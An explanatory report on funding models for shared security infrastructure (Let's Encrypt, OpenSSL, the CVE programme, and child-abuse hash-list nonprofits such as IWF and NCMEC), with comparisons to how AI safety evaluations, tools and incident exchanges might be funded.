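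### Why much of the web had no encryption

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, stops people on the network between a browser and a website from reading or altering the data they exchange. The browser first needs evidence that it has reached the real site, which a certificate provides. A certificate is a small file that links the site's name to an encryption key. It is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to check who controls the site.

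*Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and others who built the service, puts the average price of a one-year certificate from the five largest authorities at $178 in 2015. The cheapest of the five charged $69. Installing a certificate often took an administrator more than an hour and had to be repeated every year or so. One authority, StartCom, gave free certificates to non-commercial sites but charged to cancel them. This charge became a problem in 2014, when a flaw in OpenSSL, an underfunded encryption program used by many websites, forced many sites to replace their certificates.

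A bank would pay for a certificate because fraud could cost it money, but the owner of a small blog had much less reason to, since most of the benefit went to visitors. As late as 2015, between 55% and 70% of the pages loaded in Google Chrome had no encryption.

### What the start cost

In 2012 a group from the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, was designing a way to issue certificates automatically. Separately, a group at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was planning a free certificate authority. The two groups joined forces in May 2013 and founded the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). They made it a nonprofit because they thought having no owners and no profit motive would help keep it trustworthy.

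The main obstacle was that browsers did not yet trust ISRG. Even if every browser maker had accepted it at once, older phones and computers might not have recognised its certificates for years. ISRG looked into buying a signing key that browsers already trusted, at an estimated $1m to $8m, and made a few offers. In October 2014 it instead signed an agreement with IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, which vouched for ISRG's certificates and provided secure space for its servers.

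In late 2014 Mozilla, the EFF, the network equipment maker Cisco and the content delivery company Akamai promised to pay for equipment, hosting and the first staff. Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate in September 2015, 28 months after ISRG was founded, and opened to the public that December.

Tax filings in ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group* show that the group (ISRG) spent $107,189 in 2014 and $976,372 in 2015, or about $1.1m in total. The true cost was higher because other organisations lent their engineers. ISRG had no full-time employee until April 2015 and paid its executive director, Josh Aas, nothing in either year. If seven borrowed people each gave half their time for two years, at $200,000 a year for a full-time engineer, their time would have added $1.4m to the cost.

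A pre-seed grant from Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind could cover the $1.1m in cash, but these grants last at most 18 months, so a similar team would need a second grant before issuing its first certificate.

### Less than two cents per site

Let's Encrypt can serve so many sites because computers do all the checking:

1. A program on the website's server asks for a certificate.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code.
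3. The program usually puts the code at an agreed address on the site, which only someone who controls the site should be able to do.
4. Let's Encrypt looks for the code from several parts of the internet, so that an attacker who hijacks one route cannot easily fool it.
5. If the code is there, Let's Encrypt signs the certificate. The program installs it and starts again before it expires.

Nobody at Let's Encrypt can issue a certificate by hand. This keeps costs down and prevents the human errors that have led other authorities to issue certificates to the wrong people. Free certificates also make automation easier, because a hosting company can cover every customer's site without arranging thousands of payments.

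| | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ISRG's spending | $3.0m | $7.9m |
| Sites served around the end of the year | 155m | 492m |
| Spending per site | 1.9 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Staff the following year | 13 | 25 |

The 2018 figure for sites is a count of domain names, so the two years may not be exactly comparable. In 2015, the cheapest of the five large authorities charged more than 4,000 times what ISRG spent per site in 2024. ISRG has not published its 2025 spending in dollars, but even $10m would be 1.3 cents for each of that year's 762m sites.

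By 2024 ISRG also ran other projects, so 1.6 cents per site overstates the cost of Let's Encrypt. In the first ten months of 2025, ISRG spent 51% of its money on Let's Encrypt, 26% on two other projects, and the rest on administration and fundraising. If the split was the same in 2024, and overheads are divided in proportion to spending on each project, Let's Encrypt cost about 1.1 cents per site.

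ISRG's accounts leave out work that others pay for or donate. The EFF maintains Certbot, a program for obtaining certificates. It is used for nearly 50m domains, according to *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026). Volunteers answer users' questions, and companies donate services.

### Sponsors, grants and small gifts

ISRG has never sold certificates. At first it relied almost entirely on large gifts from technology companies, but its sources of income have since become more varied.

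| Source of income | 2018 | January to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate sponsorship | 83% | 40% |
| Grants | 14%, including major gifts | 24% |
| Other contributions | 3%, from individuals | 23% |
| Divvi Up, a service for collecting statistics privately | none | 9% |
| Interest and dividends | none | 4% |

Companies sponsor ISRG at fixed annual levels. An early price list, Let's Encrypt's *Become a Sponsor*, listed Platinum at $350,000, Gold at $150,000 and Silver at $50,000 if the company had at least 1,000 employees. Platinum sponsors that committed for three years paid $300,000 a year, so ISRG gave up some income for more predictability. At the full price, one Platinum sponsor would have covered about 12% of ISRG's spending in 2018, so losing one would have hurt ISRG but not closed the service.

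About 80% of sponsors renew each year, according to Let's Encrypt's *Thank you to our 2023 renewing sponsors* (2023). The 70 that renewed for 2023 supplied close to 60% of the operating budget. At that rate, an organisation with 100 sponsors has to find 20 new ones a year to keep the same number. Four of ISRG's 25 staff work on fundraising, and fundraising accounts for 12% of its spending.

Despite this broad base, ISRG's income fell from $8.1m to $5.2m in 2023, while it spent $7.8m. It covered the gap of nearly $2.7m from its reserves, and a second such year would have used up most of what remained. Income recovered to $9.6m in 2024. Some of the swing may be due to when ISRG recorded multi-year gifts.

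Sponsors often gain directly. Hawk Host, a web hosting company, says in *five years of sponsoring lets encrypt* (2020) that it has secured hundreds of thousands of customers' sites at no charge to the customers. Certificates for 200,000 sites at $69 each would have cost $13.8m a year, though a large buyer would surely have negotiated a discount.

But Hawk Host would get the same certificates if it paid nothing, so sponsorship does not stop free riding. About 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services by 2019. ISRG now has nearly 100 supporting companies and organisations of every kind, according to Newsroom America's *ISRG, the Nonprofit Behind Let's Encrypt, Outlines Ways to Donate* (2026). Many hosts therefore evidently pay nothing. The service survives because it costs little enough for a minority of its users to fund.

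Grants often pay for improvements to Let's Encrypt. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is providing more than €1m until the end of 2027 for certificates that can withstand quantum computers. Granted AI's *Internet Security Research Group* lists $1.4m from four foundations, including the Ford Foundation.

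At these costs, even small gifts can also cover many sites. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) mentions a $36,864 cryptography prize that researchers at Anthropic gave to ISRG. At 1.6 cents per site, that would cover about 2.3m sites for a year.

### How much of the change was due to Let's Encrypt?

The share of Firefox page loads encrypted with HTTPS rose from 27% in 2013 to 78% in 2023, according to *Celebrating Ten Years of Encrypting the Web with Let’s Encrypt* (Hoffman-Andrews, 2023). ISRG now puts the share above 95% in many parts of the world.

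Let's Encrypt's certificates directly protected only a small part of encrypted web traffic, at least in the early years. The encrypted share of page loads in Chrome roughly doubled between 2015 and 2019, to between 72% and 95%. But in January 2019, only 3.6% of the secure connections from users of Firefox's test version relied on a Let's Encrypt certificate. The biggest sites mostly used other certificate authorities.

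Encryption was also spreading before the service opened. eWeek reported in 2016 that about 39.5% of page loads were encrypted when Let's Encrypt launched, well above Firefox's 27% for 2013. Browser makers later pressed websites to encrypt too. In 2018, for example, Chrome began to label all unencrypted pages "not secure".

The effect looks much larger when measured by the number of websites. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 57% of all valid certificates, and most of the sites that used it were new to encryption. Popular sites were an exception. Of the Let's Encrypt users that had stayed in the top million since 2015, three-quarters had previously had a certificate from another authority, so they mainly saved money and effort.

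Let's Encrypt therefore probably deserves much of the credit for encrypting small websites, but far less for encrypting visits to large ones. It may also have helped indirectly with both, because free certificates made it easier for browser makers to press every site to encrypt, but that effect is hard to measure.

The paid authorities did not cut their prices in response. The average price of the same five certificates was about $185 in 2019, slightly more than in 2015. Many large customers wanted checks on their company's identity, which Let's Encrypt does not offer.

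### Relying on one nonprofit

Let's Encrypt issued 54.4% of public certificates in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Let's Encrypt Commits to Merkle Tree Certificates for Post-Quantum HTTPS* (2026). A long outage would therefore affect much of the web. ISRG advises sites to renew after two-thirds of a certificate's life, which leaves 30 days to fix a problem with a 90-day certificate. Under new industry rules, it will shorten the lifetime of its standard certificates to 64 days in February 2027 and to 45 days a year later, when sites will have 15 days to fix a problem.

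If ISRG ran out of money and stopped issuing certificates, sites could start to fail about two weeks later unless they switched to another authority. The open protocol behind Let's Encrypt makes switching easier, but the remaining authorities would suddenly have to serve hundreds of millions of extra sites.

Automated services still need ongoing funding because engineers have to respond to new attacks and changing standards. On 4 December 2026, Portnoy and Warren wrote that news about encryption algorithms earlier that week would require "an urgent push from industry", and that the EFF was preparing Certbot for the change.

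### Could AI safety work run this way?

Let's Encrypt had a standard product, since browsers treat all basic certificates alike. Thanks to IdenTrust, sites could start using its certificates without waiting for browsers to change. DANE, an earlier proposal for checking websites' identities, required browser changes, and hardly anyone adopted it. Let's Encrypt also spends almost nothing on each extra site and has sponsors whose own businesses benefit. The table shows how far AI safety work meets the same conditions.

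| Condition | AI evaluation | Shared safety tools | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users need the same product | Only for fixed tests | Often | Rarely |
| Another user costs almost nothing | Only for fixed tests | Yes, apart from support | Yes, once a method works |
| Sponsors gain directly | Yes, but with a conflict of interest | Yes | Sometimes, but so do their rivals |

Evaluation is the kind of AI safety work least suited to corporate sponsorship. Let's Encrypt checks only whether the applicant controls a site, and a sponsor's money cannot change the answer. People from Cisco, Amazon Web Services and the hosting company OVHcloud therefore sit on ISRG's ten-member board with little risk to its work. It would be alarming if people from AI companies sat on the board of an organisation that evaluates those companies.

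Some evaluation can be automated. A developer can run SecureBio's virus test on each new model for little more than the cost of computing. But each investigation like the one into the Hugging Face breach takes about as much work as the last. ISRG's entire 2024 spending would pay for about 17 people at AVERI's budgeted cost per person.

Shared safety tools are the closest match to Let's Encrypt. Once someone has written a good test program or secure file format, other companies can copy it for almost nothing and save their engineers' time. A new tool could also start as Let's Encrypt did, with engineers lent by several organisations and a design that works with existing systems.

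The number of possible sponsors would depend on the tool. If only six large developers needed it and split the cost equally, losing one would cut its income by a sixth. A tool for the many businesses that use AI agents could attract dozens of sponsors and survive the loss of several. AI tools may also cost more to maintain, because a test that challenges this year's models may be too easy for next year's.

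Sponsorship suits alignment research less well, because most of the expense comes before anyone knows whether a method works, and a sponsor's rivals can read the results too. Resolution's grant alone would pay for about 20 years of ISRG's work at its 2024 spending rate. Large grants from foundations and governments suit this research better, though sponsors could perhaps pay later to maintain any software it produces.

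## OpenSSL and the CVE programme after their funding crises

OpenSSL, the free software that handles encryption on many of the sites Let's Encrypt serves, never found sponsors on the same scale. In April 2014 a serious flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to how little OpenSSL's users had paid for it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number (Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160). The US government pays for the programme through a single contract, which came within a day of running out in April 2025.

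### OpenSSL on $2,000 a year

Heartbleed came from a missing check in OpenSSL. A computer connected to a server can send a short message and ask for it back, to confirm the connection still works. The request states how long the message is, and OpenSSL did not compare that figure with the real length. An attacker could send a single word, describe it as 64,000 characters long, and receive the word plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

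Steve Marquess managed OpenSSL's money through the OpenSSL Software Foundation. *Economics of free software* (2014) quotes him as saying that the foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations, and that its total annual revenue had never passed $1m in its five years. ACM Queue calculated that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours a year from a good programmer, to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

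The foundation also sold support contracts and consulting, which brought in more than donations did. But this income paid for work that particular customers wanted, and nobody was buying a general check of old code. According to IT Pro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*, OpenSSL had one full-time employee, but Marquess thought it needed about six. He told LinuxInsider that the developers were mostly volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere.

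Heartbleed brought OpenSSL sympathy but little money. About 200 people donated, and eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* put the total at $9,000 shortly after the news broke. Marquess did not expect donations to continue at that rate and said they would be far too little even if they did. Donations of $9,000 a week would have come to $468,000 a year, enough for two engineers at $200,000 each. Marquess wanted the companies that relied on OpenSSL to fund it.

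### What the companies did

On 24 April 2014, 17 days after the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL became public, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a pooled fund for neglected open-source projects. O'Neill's *Facebook, Google pledge $3.9 million for open-source initiative* reported that each company had promised $100,000 a year for three years, which implies 13 companies. Five more joined in May, bringing the total to $5.4m (Internet News, *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*, 2014), or $1.8m a year.

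The first recipients were OpenSSL, the remote login program OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, and the Linux Foundation (2014) announced that the Open Crypto Audit Project would check OpenSSL's code. Marquess wanted six developers, who at $200,000 each would have taken two-thirds of the fund's yearly income.

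In *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response*, the Linux Foundation promised to review projects and find the neediest before a crisis, instead of asking for money after one. ACM Queue was sceptical, because many other projects were still short of money. Its scepticism was reasonable, since the original pledges covered only three years and the initiative later put more of its effort into surveys of important software and a badge for projects that followed good security practice. In December 2021 another severe flaw appeared in Log4j, a volunteer-maintained tool used by a great many business programs.

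By then the initiative had become part of its successor, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation launched in 2020. A related project, Alpha-Omega, followed in 2022 with $5m from Google and Microsoft. It aimed to work closely with the most critical open-source projects and run automated checks on thousands of others.

AI companies are now among the main donors. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5m in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, so the grants average $2.5m from each of five corporate groups. The total is slightly more than the AI Safety Fund raised from all its supporters. These donors run the software themselves, as do the backers of Akrites, the Linux Foundation's shared repair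 team.

Their own products have also added to the work. AWS said the money would help projects deal with a surge of vulnerability reports that people had written or improved with AI. It cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified and validated more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. A single maintainer who needed one working day to check and repair each flaw would take more than two years to get through 500. Finding the flaws is still useful because attackers can use AI to find them too, but only if somebody has time to repair them.

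Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* argues that targeted grants can lead to lasting improvements. That is plausible for an audit or a better testing system, which stays useful after the grant ends. But a project needs to pay someone to answer reports every week for as long as people use the software.

### Germany's maintenance contracts

The German government treats maintaining open-source software as a public responsibility. In October 2022 it started the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays people to maintain open-source projects that the economy and public services depend on.

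The agency looks for software components that many other programs use and that are short of money or people. It also considers whether the work is in the public interest and whether the applicants can do it. It does not usually fund prototypes or applications aimed at ordinary users, because those have other sources of money and a new application does not repair the code underneath. An applicant proposes a set of tasks, such as clearing a backlog of bugs, improving tests or making releases more secure. The two sides then agree milestones and prices, which start at around €50,000, and sign a contract.

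Contracts suit maintenance better than prizes for new ideas, because the agency can list routine tasks and check that they are done. Contracts can also fund substantial changes, such as the quantum-resistant certificates at Let's Encrypt. Another contract, worth about €686,000, went to the FreeBSD Foundation to modernise the FreeBSD operating system.

In its first two years the agency committed more than €23m to 60 projects, an average of about €390,000 each. Its commitments came to roughly €12m a year, several times the annual income of the Core Infrastructure Initiative. It is easy to confirm that a project has better tests or fewer open bugs, but much harder to show that the money prevented a second Heartbleed, because nobody can observe the flaws that would have appeared without the funding.

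The agency's contracts also end, and its funding depends on the German federal budget. A project that relied mainly on these contracts would avoid the underfunding that OpenSSL faced, but it would depend on a single government funder, like the CVE programme.

### One catalogue and one payer

When a researcher finds a flaw, the CVE programme gives it a number that software makers, governments and security teams can all use. Jen Easterly, a former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), compared the programme to a library's cataloguing system. CISA pays for the programme. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has run it since 1999.

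More than 530 organisations worldwide, including software companies and research groups, can assign CVE numbers within their own areas. CISA does not pay them for this work, so the industry already contributes a lot of labour. But MITRE runs the central system, and CISA is the programme's only federal sponsor. Many security companies sell products that use the catalogue, which is free to everyone.

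The CVE programme's annual cost is unclear, and CISA has not published a separate budget for it. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) cites federal records showing an award of about $40m for the previous year, while The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* puts the whole contract at $57.8m. The contract also covers related programmes, so neither figure is the annual cost of CVE alone.

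### Two days in April 2025

On Tuesday 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, warned the CVE programme's board in a letter that the contract would expire the next day. The letter reached the press the same day. MITRE said it would stop adding new flaws if the contract expired. Old records would have remained available on GitHub but would soon have been out of date.

That evening CISA used an option in the contract to extend it for 11 months, to 16 March 2026. The public learned of the extension on Wednesday morning. When the board met that afternoon, its members heard that there would be no interruption, according to the minutes (CVE Board, 2025).

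CISA denied that money had been the problem. Matt Hartman, a senior official there, blamed "a contract administration issue". A CISA official later said that a broad review of the agency's contracts had delayed the renewal. The speed of the extension supports this account, since CISA evidently had money it could use. But people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had previously been in doubt until the last minute. Pete Allor, a board member, later said that CVE used to compete with other projects for whatever was left in CISA's budget.

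Both accounts can be true, and the result for users would have been the same. A programme can stop because nobody has signed its renewal, even if its sponsor has enough money in the budget.

Before the extension became public, several board members announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they had been planning for a year. They wanted to move the catalogue out of a single government's control. Kent Landfield, one of the foundation's officers, told Livesay that other organisations had asked how they could help pay (*Nonprofit foundation seeks to ensure funding for vulnerability database amid CISA turbulence*, 2025). CyberScoop's *GCVE launches as a decentralized system for tracking software vulnerabilities* reports that Allor, the foundation's treasurer, hoped to name backers soon and start work by the end of 2025.

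### Why CISA wanted to keep it

CISA (2025) argued against handing CVE to a private body in its September 2025 plan for the programme. Software companies benefit when flaws in other companies' products are disclosed, but can lose customers when their own are. If they paid for the catalogue, they might influence what it contained. Nick Andersen went further in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, writing that "industry capture" would put American lives at risk. Andersen is a CISA official, so the agency was also defending its own role.

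Some ways of charging companies would worsen the conflict of interest. One KrebsOnSecurity reader suggested charging companies for each flaw recorded in their products, hoping this would encourage better software. But it would also give companies a reason to keep flaws out of the catalogue. A levy based on revenue would avoid that problem, because a company could not lower its bill by hiding a flaw.

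CISA promised to keep investing in the CVE programme and to look into other sources of funding. It also accepted that the programme needed more international representation.

### What happened when the extension ran out

The CVE programme continued past March 2026. In January, board members heard that there was no funding cliff and that planning extended well beyond March (CVE Board minutes, 2026). CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) then reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Sources told CSO that the programme now had a protected line in CISA's budget. Allor said the programme had previously depended on leftover money, but now "it will be funded".

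The contract's terms are secret. One board member repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE refused. Another person close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The board cannot easily plan around funding when it doesn't know the amount or end date. Outsiders cannot tell how much CISA would have to pay to improve the service.

The new arrangement also made the search for other donors less urgent. Allor told CSO that the CVE Foundation was reconsidering its plans: "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" This looks like crowding out, because government money made the programme safer for now but weakened the case for an alternative that might be needed if the money stopped again.

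A protected budget line is a weaker safeguard for a programme than a legal duty to run it. Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) quotes a congressional staff member as saying that CISA has permission to run CVE, but that no law specifically requires it to. An amendment to the annual defence bill would have added that requirement, created a 15-member board with power to set policy, and required a ten-year plan to modernise the programme.

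Tod Beardsley, a board member who analysed the amendment for runZero (2026), also found two useful financial changes. The amendment would have let CISA keep any money Congress provided until it was spent, instead of losing it at the end of the year, and accept voluntary contributions from other countries. But the House of Representatives never voted on the amendment because the committee that chooses which amendments reach the floor did not select it, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

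Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helps to oversee the programme at CISA, welcomed the proposal's legal recognition of it but worried that detailed rules would make it harder to adapt. One such adaptation was a pilot scheme that lets selected AI companies assign numbers to flaws their own models find. The need to adapt is growing with the number of records. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 by mid-September 2026 and that forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of the year, with AI-assisted research driving the increase.

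### Would rival catalogues help?

European organisations had begun to build alternatives. They differ in how far they depend on CVE.

| System | Who runs it | How it relates to CVE |
|---|---|---|
| European Union Vulnerability Database | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Gives its own numbers but relies on CVE's to identify flaws |
| Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE) | CIRCL, a security response centre in Luxembourg | Includes every CVE number, and lets approved organisations issue new ones independently |

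GCVE's design removes the central point of failure, so European organisations could go on numbering flaws if MITRE stopped work. Each organisation gets a permanent prefix and can then number flaws by its own rules, whereas CVE requires it to follow central ones. The prefix 0 is reserved for CVE, so CVE-2023-40224 becomes GCVE-0-2023-40224. In January 2026 GCVE also launched a public database that combines more than 25 sources (GCVE, 2026).

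The objection is that a catalogue like CVE is valuable mainly because everyone uses the same one. Suppose a hospital gets three warnings about its patient records system, each with a number from a different catalogue. Its staff have to find out whether they need to fix one flaw or three before they can be sure the system is safe, and an attacker can exploit the delay.

Linking catalogues can help, but it adds work. If CVE and four rivals each listed all 96,000 flaws expected in 2026, linking every rival record to its CVE number would take 384,000 links. Without a common reference, linking all five catalogues directly to one another would take 960,000. Software could make most of these links, but matching is difficult when one catalogue lists a problem as a single flaw and another lists it as two.

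Duplicates also occur within CVE. The board's minutes from April 2025 describe an organisation that assigned new numbers to flaws that others had already numbered. It quickly withdrew the duplicates after the body overseeing it got in touch. Two independent organisations under GCVE might agree to correct such a mistake, but no central authority could require them to.

So far neither system has split the numbering, because both include CVE's identifiers. The risk of a split would grow if many flaws received only a GCVE number, or if governments required different catalogues. CSO reported that people had begun to discuss changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE. Beardsley fears that formal US control could push other countries in the same direction and undo 25 years of work on a common system.

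The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes that governments, philanthropies and industry jointly fund a single Global Vulnerability Catalog, which would keep the existing numbers and records. Each country or region could then build its own services on top, such as advice on which flaws to repair first. Countries would probably disagree about who controlled the shared catalogue, but a hospital would still see one number for each flaw.

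In November 2025, ENISA became one of the bodies that oversee groups of organisations that assign CVE numbers. By August 2026 it wanted the same top-level status as CISA and MITRE. About a fifth of the organisations that assign numbers are European. If ENISA could also run a working copy of the central system, a lapse in the American contract would be much less dangerous. ENISA would need to practise taking over, because publishing hundreds of new records a day requires more than a copy of the existing ones.

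### Many users without a payer, one payer without a substitute

OpenSSL and CVE are both public goods with users all over the world, but a remedy for one may do little for the other.

| Remedy | OpenSSL before Heartbleed | CVE in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund from users | Would have paid for developers | Would have helped if it could cover the work without CISA |
| Government maintenance contract | Would have paid for routine work | Would have helped only if it came from another government |
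| Legal duty to provide the service | Little use, since no agency was responsible for it | Would have made it harder for CISA to let the contract lapse |
| Cash reserve | OpenSSL had too little income to build one | Would have kept the service running while officials sorted out the contract |
| Independent replacement | Possible, because anyone may copy the code | Risky unless it used the same numbers |

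After Heartbleed, developers from the OpenBSD operating system copied OpenSSL's code to create a replacement, LibreSSL, and Google made its own version, BoringSSL. Splitting the work among three projects spreads scarce skilled developers more thinly, but websites can use different encryption software and still connect to the same browsers. Users of a catalogue such as CVE can't divide among alternatives in this way, because they need to refer to the same flaw by the same name.

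An AI incident exchange like the proposed SAFE would start with OpenSSL's weakness, because it has many potential users and no known funder. If a government then agreed to pay for all of it, the exchange would instead have CVE's weakness, dependence on a single funder. With a $5m reserve, the invented exchange that costs $10m a year could run for six months after losing its only funder. If it had five equal funders and lost one, the reserve would cover the gap for two and a half years.

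The exchange would also need to avoid competing with similar services over basic definitions. Two exchanges could serve different regions and raise money separately, but analysts would struggle to count repeated failures if the same accident appeared in both under different names. A shared numbering system would be much easier to agree on before either exchange had thousands of records.

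## Shared child-protection services for online platforms

Many online platforms compete for users but use the same lists of known child sexual abuse images. The table shows three nonprofits that give platforms a common safeguard and raise money in different ways.

| Organisation | What platforms get | Main source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), Britain | Lists of known abuse images and web pages | Membership dues | £7.05m in the year to March 2025 |
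| National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), United States | A legally required reporting line and a list of known images | The US government | $64.5m in 2024 |
| Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), United States | Free software for finding, reviewing and reporting abuse | Gifts from companies and foundations | More than $27m for four years |

### How one check protects every platform

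A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short code that software calculates from an image or video. When analysts at one organisation confirm that an image shows abuse, they add its hash to a shared list. Each platform calculates the hash of every new upload and compares it with the list, so it can block a known image before anyone sees it. The list contains only codes, so organisations can share it without spreading the images, and another platform can use it at almost no extra cost. Sharing helps because offenders circulate the same files for years. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, fewer than half of the 29.4m images that companies reported in 2025 were unique, and images of one child have appeared more than 1.4m times over 20 years.

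### Dues that rise with a company's size

London's Metropolitan Police and a trade association for internet providers founded the IWF in 1996, according to Open Rights Group's *Internet Watch Foundation*. Providers used its list of web pages to block access to abuse images, and in 2015 the IWF also began to hash the images. In 2025 it assessed 451,210 reports and added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list, according to IWF's *Annual Report 2025*.

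IWF members pay from about £1,000 to more than £90,000 a year, depending on their industry and size. The charges can rise each year with inflation, according to IWF's *Fees*. The table is based on IWF's *Trustees' Annual Report & Accounts*.

| Source of income | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership dues | £4.45m | £4.86m |
| Nominet, which runs the .uk web domain | £0.78m | £0.80m |
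| Home Office, a British government department | £0.37m | £0.53m |
| Other grants and partnerships | £0.67m | £0.45m |
| Donations, interest and other income | £0.68m | £0.41m |
| Total | £6.95m | £7.05m |

Dues supplied 69% of the IWF's income in the latest year. Its 210 members paid about £23,000 each on average. If every member paid that amount, the smallest companies would owe about 23 times what they pay now, and many would probably leave. A member paying £90,000 supplies less than 2% of the dues, so the IWF could lose a few of its largest members and keep operating.

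The IWF's spending rose by 94% between the financial years ending in 2021 and 2025, while its income rose by 56%, according to figures in the Charity Commission's *Financial history INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION*. It ended the latest year with a deficit of £96,000, partly because it was spending money it had saved for expansion and a new office. It still had general reserves of £5.4m, more than the £4.8m it thinks it needs to run its hotline and essential support for a year.

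### What members get for their money

Unlike Let's Encrypt, the IWF can withhold its service from companies that do not pay. This makes free riding harder and is probably the main reason dues work so well. Members can also talk to IWF analysts about how abusive images appear on their services. The IWF offers separate packages for providers of generative AI models and virtual private networks.

But withholding the list also leaves some platforms unprotected, and offenders can move to them. So in April 2025 the IWF announced Image Intercept, which lets small platforms check uploads against its hashes for free. The list then held about 2.9m hashes, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *The Internet Watch Foundation reports record levels of child sexual abuse webpages* (2025). The government supported the scheme, according to the IWF's *Teens face 'crisis' of online sexual exploitation* (2025).

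Some small members may now stop paying and use the free tool. If 50 members paying £1,000 each did so, the IWF would lose £50,000, or about 1% of its dues. It can afford this loss as long as the free service stays closed to the larger companies that provide most of the money.

### Can members influence the list?

Paying members have some power over the IWF. They can nominate people to a Funding Council, which elects three of the 11 trustees. One of the two vice-chairs comes from industry and sits on the three-person committee that runs the search for a new chair, alongside the other vice-chair and an independent person. The board sets the fees "in conjunction with our Members".

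There is no public evidence that members use this power to change the lists, and they have little reason to try. The IWF's analysts judge whether an image is criminal, and a platform gains almost nothing if a criminal image stays off the list. Industry funding therefore suits hash lists much better than it suits AI evaluations.

Members have more at stake in how thoroughly the law makes them search for criminal images. The IWF has complained that end-to-end encryption, which many messaging services offer, prevents platforms from finding these images. It has also urged Ofcom, the British regulator, to be more ambitious. Some members would presumably prefer it to stay quiet on both subjects. But stricter rules could bring the IWF more members, so it has some self-interest in its position.

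If analysts wrongly add a legal image to a shared hash list, every platform that uses the list may block it. NCMEC's analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies.

### NCMEC's federal money and growing workload

NCMEC opened in 1984, three years after the abduction and murder of six-year-old Adam Walsh, whose parents helped found it. It still helps find missing children. In 1998 it launched the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected online child exploitation and passes them to police around the world.

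By law, US companies must report any abuse images they become aware of to the CyberTipline. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children.

Most of NCMEC's money comes from the government. Its revenue in 2024 was $64.5m, according to ProPublica's *National Center For Missing And Exploited Children*. Government contracts and grants made up $50.3m of that, or 78%, based on the figures in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 358767*. The rest came from gifts, investments and other sources. Technology companies also give some help. Meta, for example, supported the development of the software that NCMEC uses to share reports with police.

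Federal funding for NCMEC has hardly grown since Congress gave it more work by widening platforms' duty to report. NCMEC spent $49.0m of federal money in 2023, according to ProcurementExpress' *The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children*, and $50.3m in 2025, about 3% more, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 407397* (2026). Over the same period, trafficking reports from platforms rose from 8,480 to 105,877, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

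The total number of reports has grown more slowly. NCMEC's *2024 Annual Report* puts it at more than 390,000 a week, and the 21.3m reports in 2025 average about 410,000 a week. But reports of online enticement more than doubled in 2025, to 1.4m, and they probably take longer to assess than images that match a known hash. If staff spent one minute on each 2025 report, it would take more than 200 people working full time. In 2024 NCMEC had just over 450 employees for everything it does.

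Software can sort many of the reports, but only if companies fill them in properly. In 2025 Amazon AI Services sent 1.1m reports that contained no actionable information, although NCMEC says the quality improved in early 2026. Across the industry, more than 10% of reports lacked the detail needed to show where the offence took place. About one report in 400 was urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, and useless reports make those harder to find.

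Companies have a reason to report too much because failing to report can break the law, while NCMEC and the police bear most of the burden of poor reports. A charge for each report would also discourage useful reports, so a compulsory levy would again work better if based on revenue.

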